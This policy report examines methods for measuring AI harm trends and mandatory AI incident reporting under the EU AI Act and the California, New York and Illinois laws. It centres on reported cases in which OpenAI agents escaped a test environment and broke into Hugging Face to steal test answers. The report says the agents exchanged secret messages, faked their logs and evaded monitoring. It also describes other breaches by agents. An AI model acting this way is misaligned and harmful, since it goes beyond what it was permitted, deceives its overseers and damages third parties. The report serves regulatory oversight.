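Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts decide exactly what they are counting before they consult a database. Their framework, SORT, builds a question from four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. An example is how many crashes with injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a year.

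The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods. If harm doubles while exposure triples, harm per exposure has fallen by a third. In the framework, a trend is "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when both rise. When exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure rises and "receding" if harm per exposure also falls. The analyst also gives each estimate a margin of error, such as a factor of two, which means the true number is probably between half and double the estimate. A simulation uses these margins to calculate the probability of each category, and the trend is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is weak.

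| Type of incident | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle crashes, US, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | mitigating (91 percent) |
| Chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, US, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | mitigating (59 percent) |
| Wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, US, 2022 to 2024 | no reliable estimate | rising at an unknown rate | unclassifiable |
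| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | direction unclear | probably rising | unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams, US, 2024 to 2025 | probably rising | probably rising | unclassifiable |

The vehicle result is the most convincing. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash figures come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage from that of Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its market share. The less favourable estimate would still put the rate at about 7.5.

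The chatbot result is much weaker. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in AIID and from 8 to 77 in AIM. Over the same period, the estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 percent. That fall depends on OpenAI's own tests of how its models handled "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to all such conversations and to every company's chatbots, including companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The estimated numbers of bad conversations are therefore probably too high, and the improvement may not extend beyond ChatGPT. Even if it does, the estimated number of bad conversations rose by about 1.6 million.

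Deliberate harms are even harder to count, because nobody records the attempts that fail. In the data on financial firms, known breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose by about 40 percent, and no source gave a separate count of the attacks that used AI. Research suggests that only about 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

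Even a precise question requires some judgement. When human raters decided which AIID entries matched the vehicle question, their average agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the chatbot question it was 0.68. These figures are rough because only three or four people rated each set. Analysts also still need the broad trackers to work out which questions to ask, because SORT can't detect a harm that nobody has thought to ask about.

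## When an incident must be reported by law

Incident trackers mostly depend on journalists, while a law can make companies disclose events that nobody outside has noticed. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will join the European Union and California in requiring some reports. These laws mostly cover grave harm that has already happened. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. Because nobody was physically hurt, the companies could argue that they had no duty to report the break-ins.

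### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls a reportable event a "serious incident". Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a legal briefing, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
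- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's, but an event that nearly caused one of these harms is not a serious incident. Like the OECD, the Commission would count harm that resulted when a clinician acted on an AI system's wrong analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If a nurse caught the error before it caused harm, there would be no serious incident to report.

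This definition applies to two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a product. Providers must report to national authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries.

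The start date of this duty is less clear. Article 73 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But the Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to report under Article 73. The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) in September 2025 and took comments until November.

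Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

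The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Under the code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, although such a breach isn't itself one of the four harms in the Act. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

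### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
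- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One odd result of these thresholds is that the developer of the world's most powerful model would not have to report the theft of its weights as a critical safety incident until someone got hurt.

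California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena found that the laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. Large developers that break California's law risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

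New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. In the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a "safety incident" included a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of its weights, unauthorised use, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. These events counted even if they hurt no one, as long as they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments replaced this definition with California's.

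| | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 at the earliest in practice |
| EU, Article 55 | providers of the most capable general-purpose models | serious incidents | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
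| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | frontier developers | critical safety incidents | 72 hours | start of 2027 |

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

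Nobody died or was physically injured, and the financial damage was limited. That left only the deception category, which requires an incident to meet several conditions at once.

For the incident to be reportable, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this was arguable, because the agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might have just been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody had said publicly whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofit METR published an investigation that found, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs make deception much easier to argue.

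The deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents got past the controls, since they reached the internet when OpenAI had tried to prevent it, but exploiting a software flaw doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The faked logs again fit the wording better, though it matters whether they helped the agents avoid detection. Drawing on a presentation by OpenAI staff, Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents had written reasoning that apparently recognised their actions as illegitimate, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to pick it out.

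The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on a set task in a closed environment, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. However, SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. How strong the breach is as evidence of increased risk depends on details such as the security of the test environment and the agents' instructions.

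California decided that the breach did not qualify. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its evidence about the logs, so the state's conclusion should carry less weight on deception than on the other conditions. METR's investigation was also limited, because it covered only 18 days and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

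This is a poor way to decide whether a company must file a short report. A regulator would need a detailed investigation to know whether the agents were deceptive or how much the risk had increased, and incident reports are supposed to help start such investigations. Under New York's earlier wording, the only real question would have been whether the breach was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, since the agents had acted on their own and OpenAI's controls had failed. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a very similar definition. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach.

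### Why the EU's answer is less clear

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to that article to support the claim that the definition arguably would not cover the breach, which is nearly the opposite of the article's conclusion about this case.

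One argument against a duty to report is that the breach caused none of the four harms. It injured no one and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so a duty would have to rest on serious harm to property, a violation of fundamental rights, or the Commission's non-binding view that cybersecurity breaches count.

Küsters instead considers which models the Act covers. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and said the model mainly responsible was one it had never released. On this reading, the Act is weakest during companies' tests of their most capable models.

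However, the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in a contained test. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". Companies do need a clearer rule, because they have to decide within days whether to report.

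Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is correct, that interpretation is reasonable, because it is hard to identify any of the four harms in this case.

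In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the incident, but Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report it. Neither gives a filing date, so even if a report exists, outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived "without undue delay".

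The AI Office can request information from companies without waiting for them to report an incident. In August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies can face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. These requests avoid much of the argument over what "serious" means, but they work best when the AI Office already has some idea what to ask about.

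### Proposals for broader reporting

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach fell outside the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so there is also pressure for a federal rule. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers don't require any harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

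In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made a more modest proposal for Britain. It recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, that regulators look for gaps in what they already collected, and that the technology ministry build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, goes furthest, recommending that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases and specifying which data companies must keep. Covering internal use would settle the dispute over Article 2(8), and covering near misses would mean that reporting no longer had to wait for one of the four harms.

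Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on what governments could learn from an event. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Regulators would have the power to revise these categories as the technology changes. This approach fits the purpose of SB 53 better than the current definition does. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and it will generate very little if companies mostly have to report only after someone has died.

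### The case for narrow thresholds

California's Office of Emergency Services defends the current threshold by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Each report takes time to prepare, often from the people trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting work to the severity of the incident. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later, or combine minor events in a periodic report. This would remove most of the burden, as long as regulators don't keep adding questions to the form.

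The risk of overwhelming an agency with reports is more serious. The EU unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Judging by the Axios figure for incidents involving agents, a duty to report all internal misbehaviour could send the unit tens of thousands of reports, and a near-miss rule that included blocked chatbot requests would produce even more. Any mandatory rule therefore needs a narrower definition of a near miss than most safety glossaries give.

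The strongest objection to a broad duty is that companies can only report what they notice, so the duty is hardest on those with the best monitoring and gives the others a reason to monitor less. Detection is already poor. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination before the Hugging Face breach, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by skipping the work that would uncover problems. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has a similar arrangement for pilots, but reporting under it is voluntary, so its success only partly supports using safe harbours in a mandatory system.

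These objections are much weaker when an AI system gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. Such events should be far rarer than blocked requests, and the victim may expose a company that stays silent. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. Lawmakers could require a brief report of any such access, even if it caused no further harm or the model was not on the market. This rule would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. It would also cover an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, which OpenAI took a month to report to the government. Whether it would cover the RubyGems case is uncertain, because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents did there.
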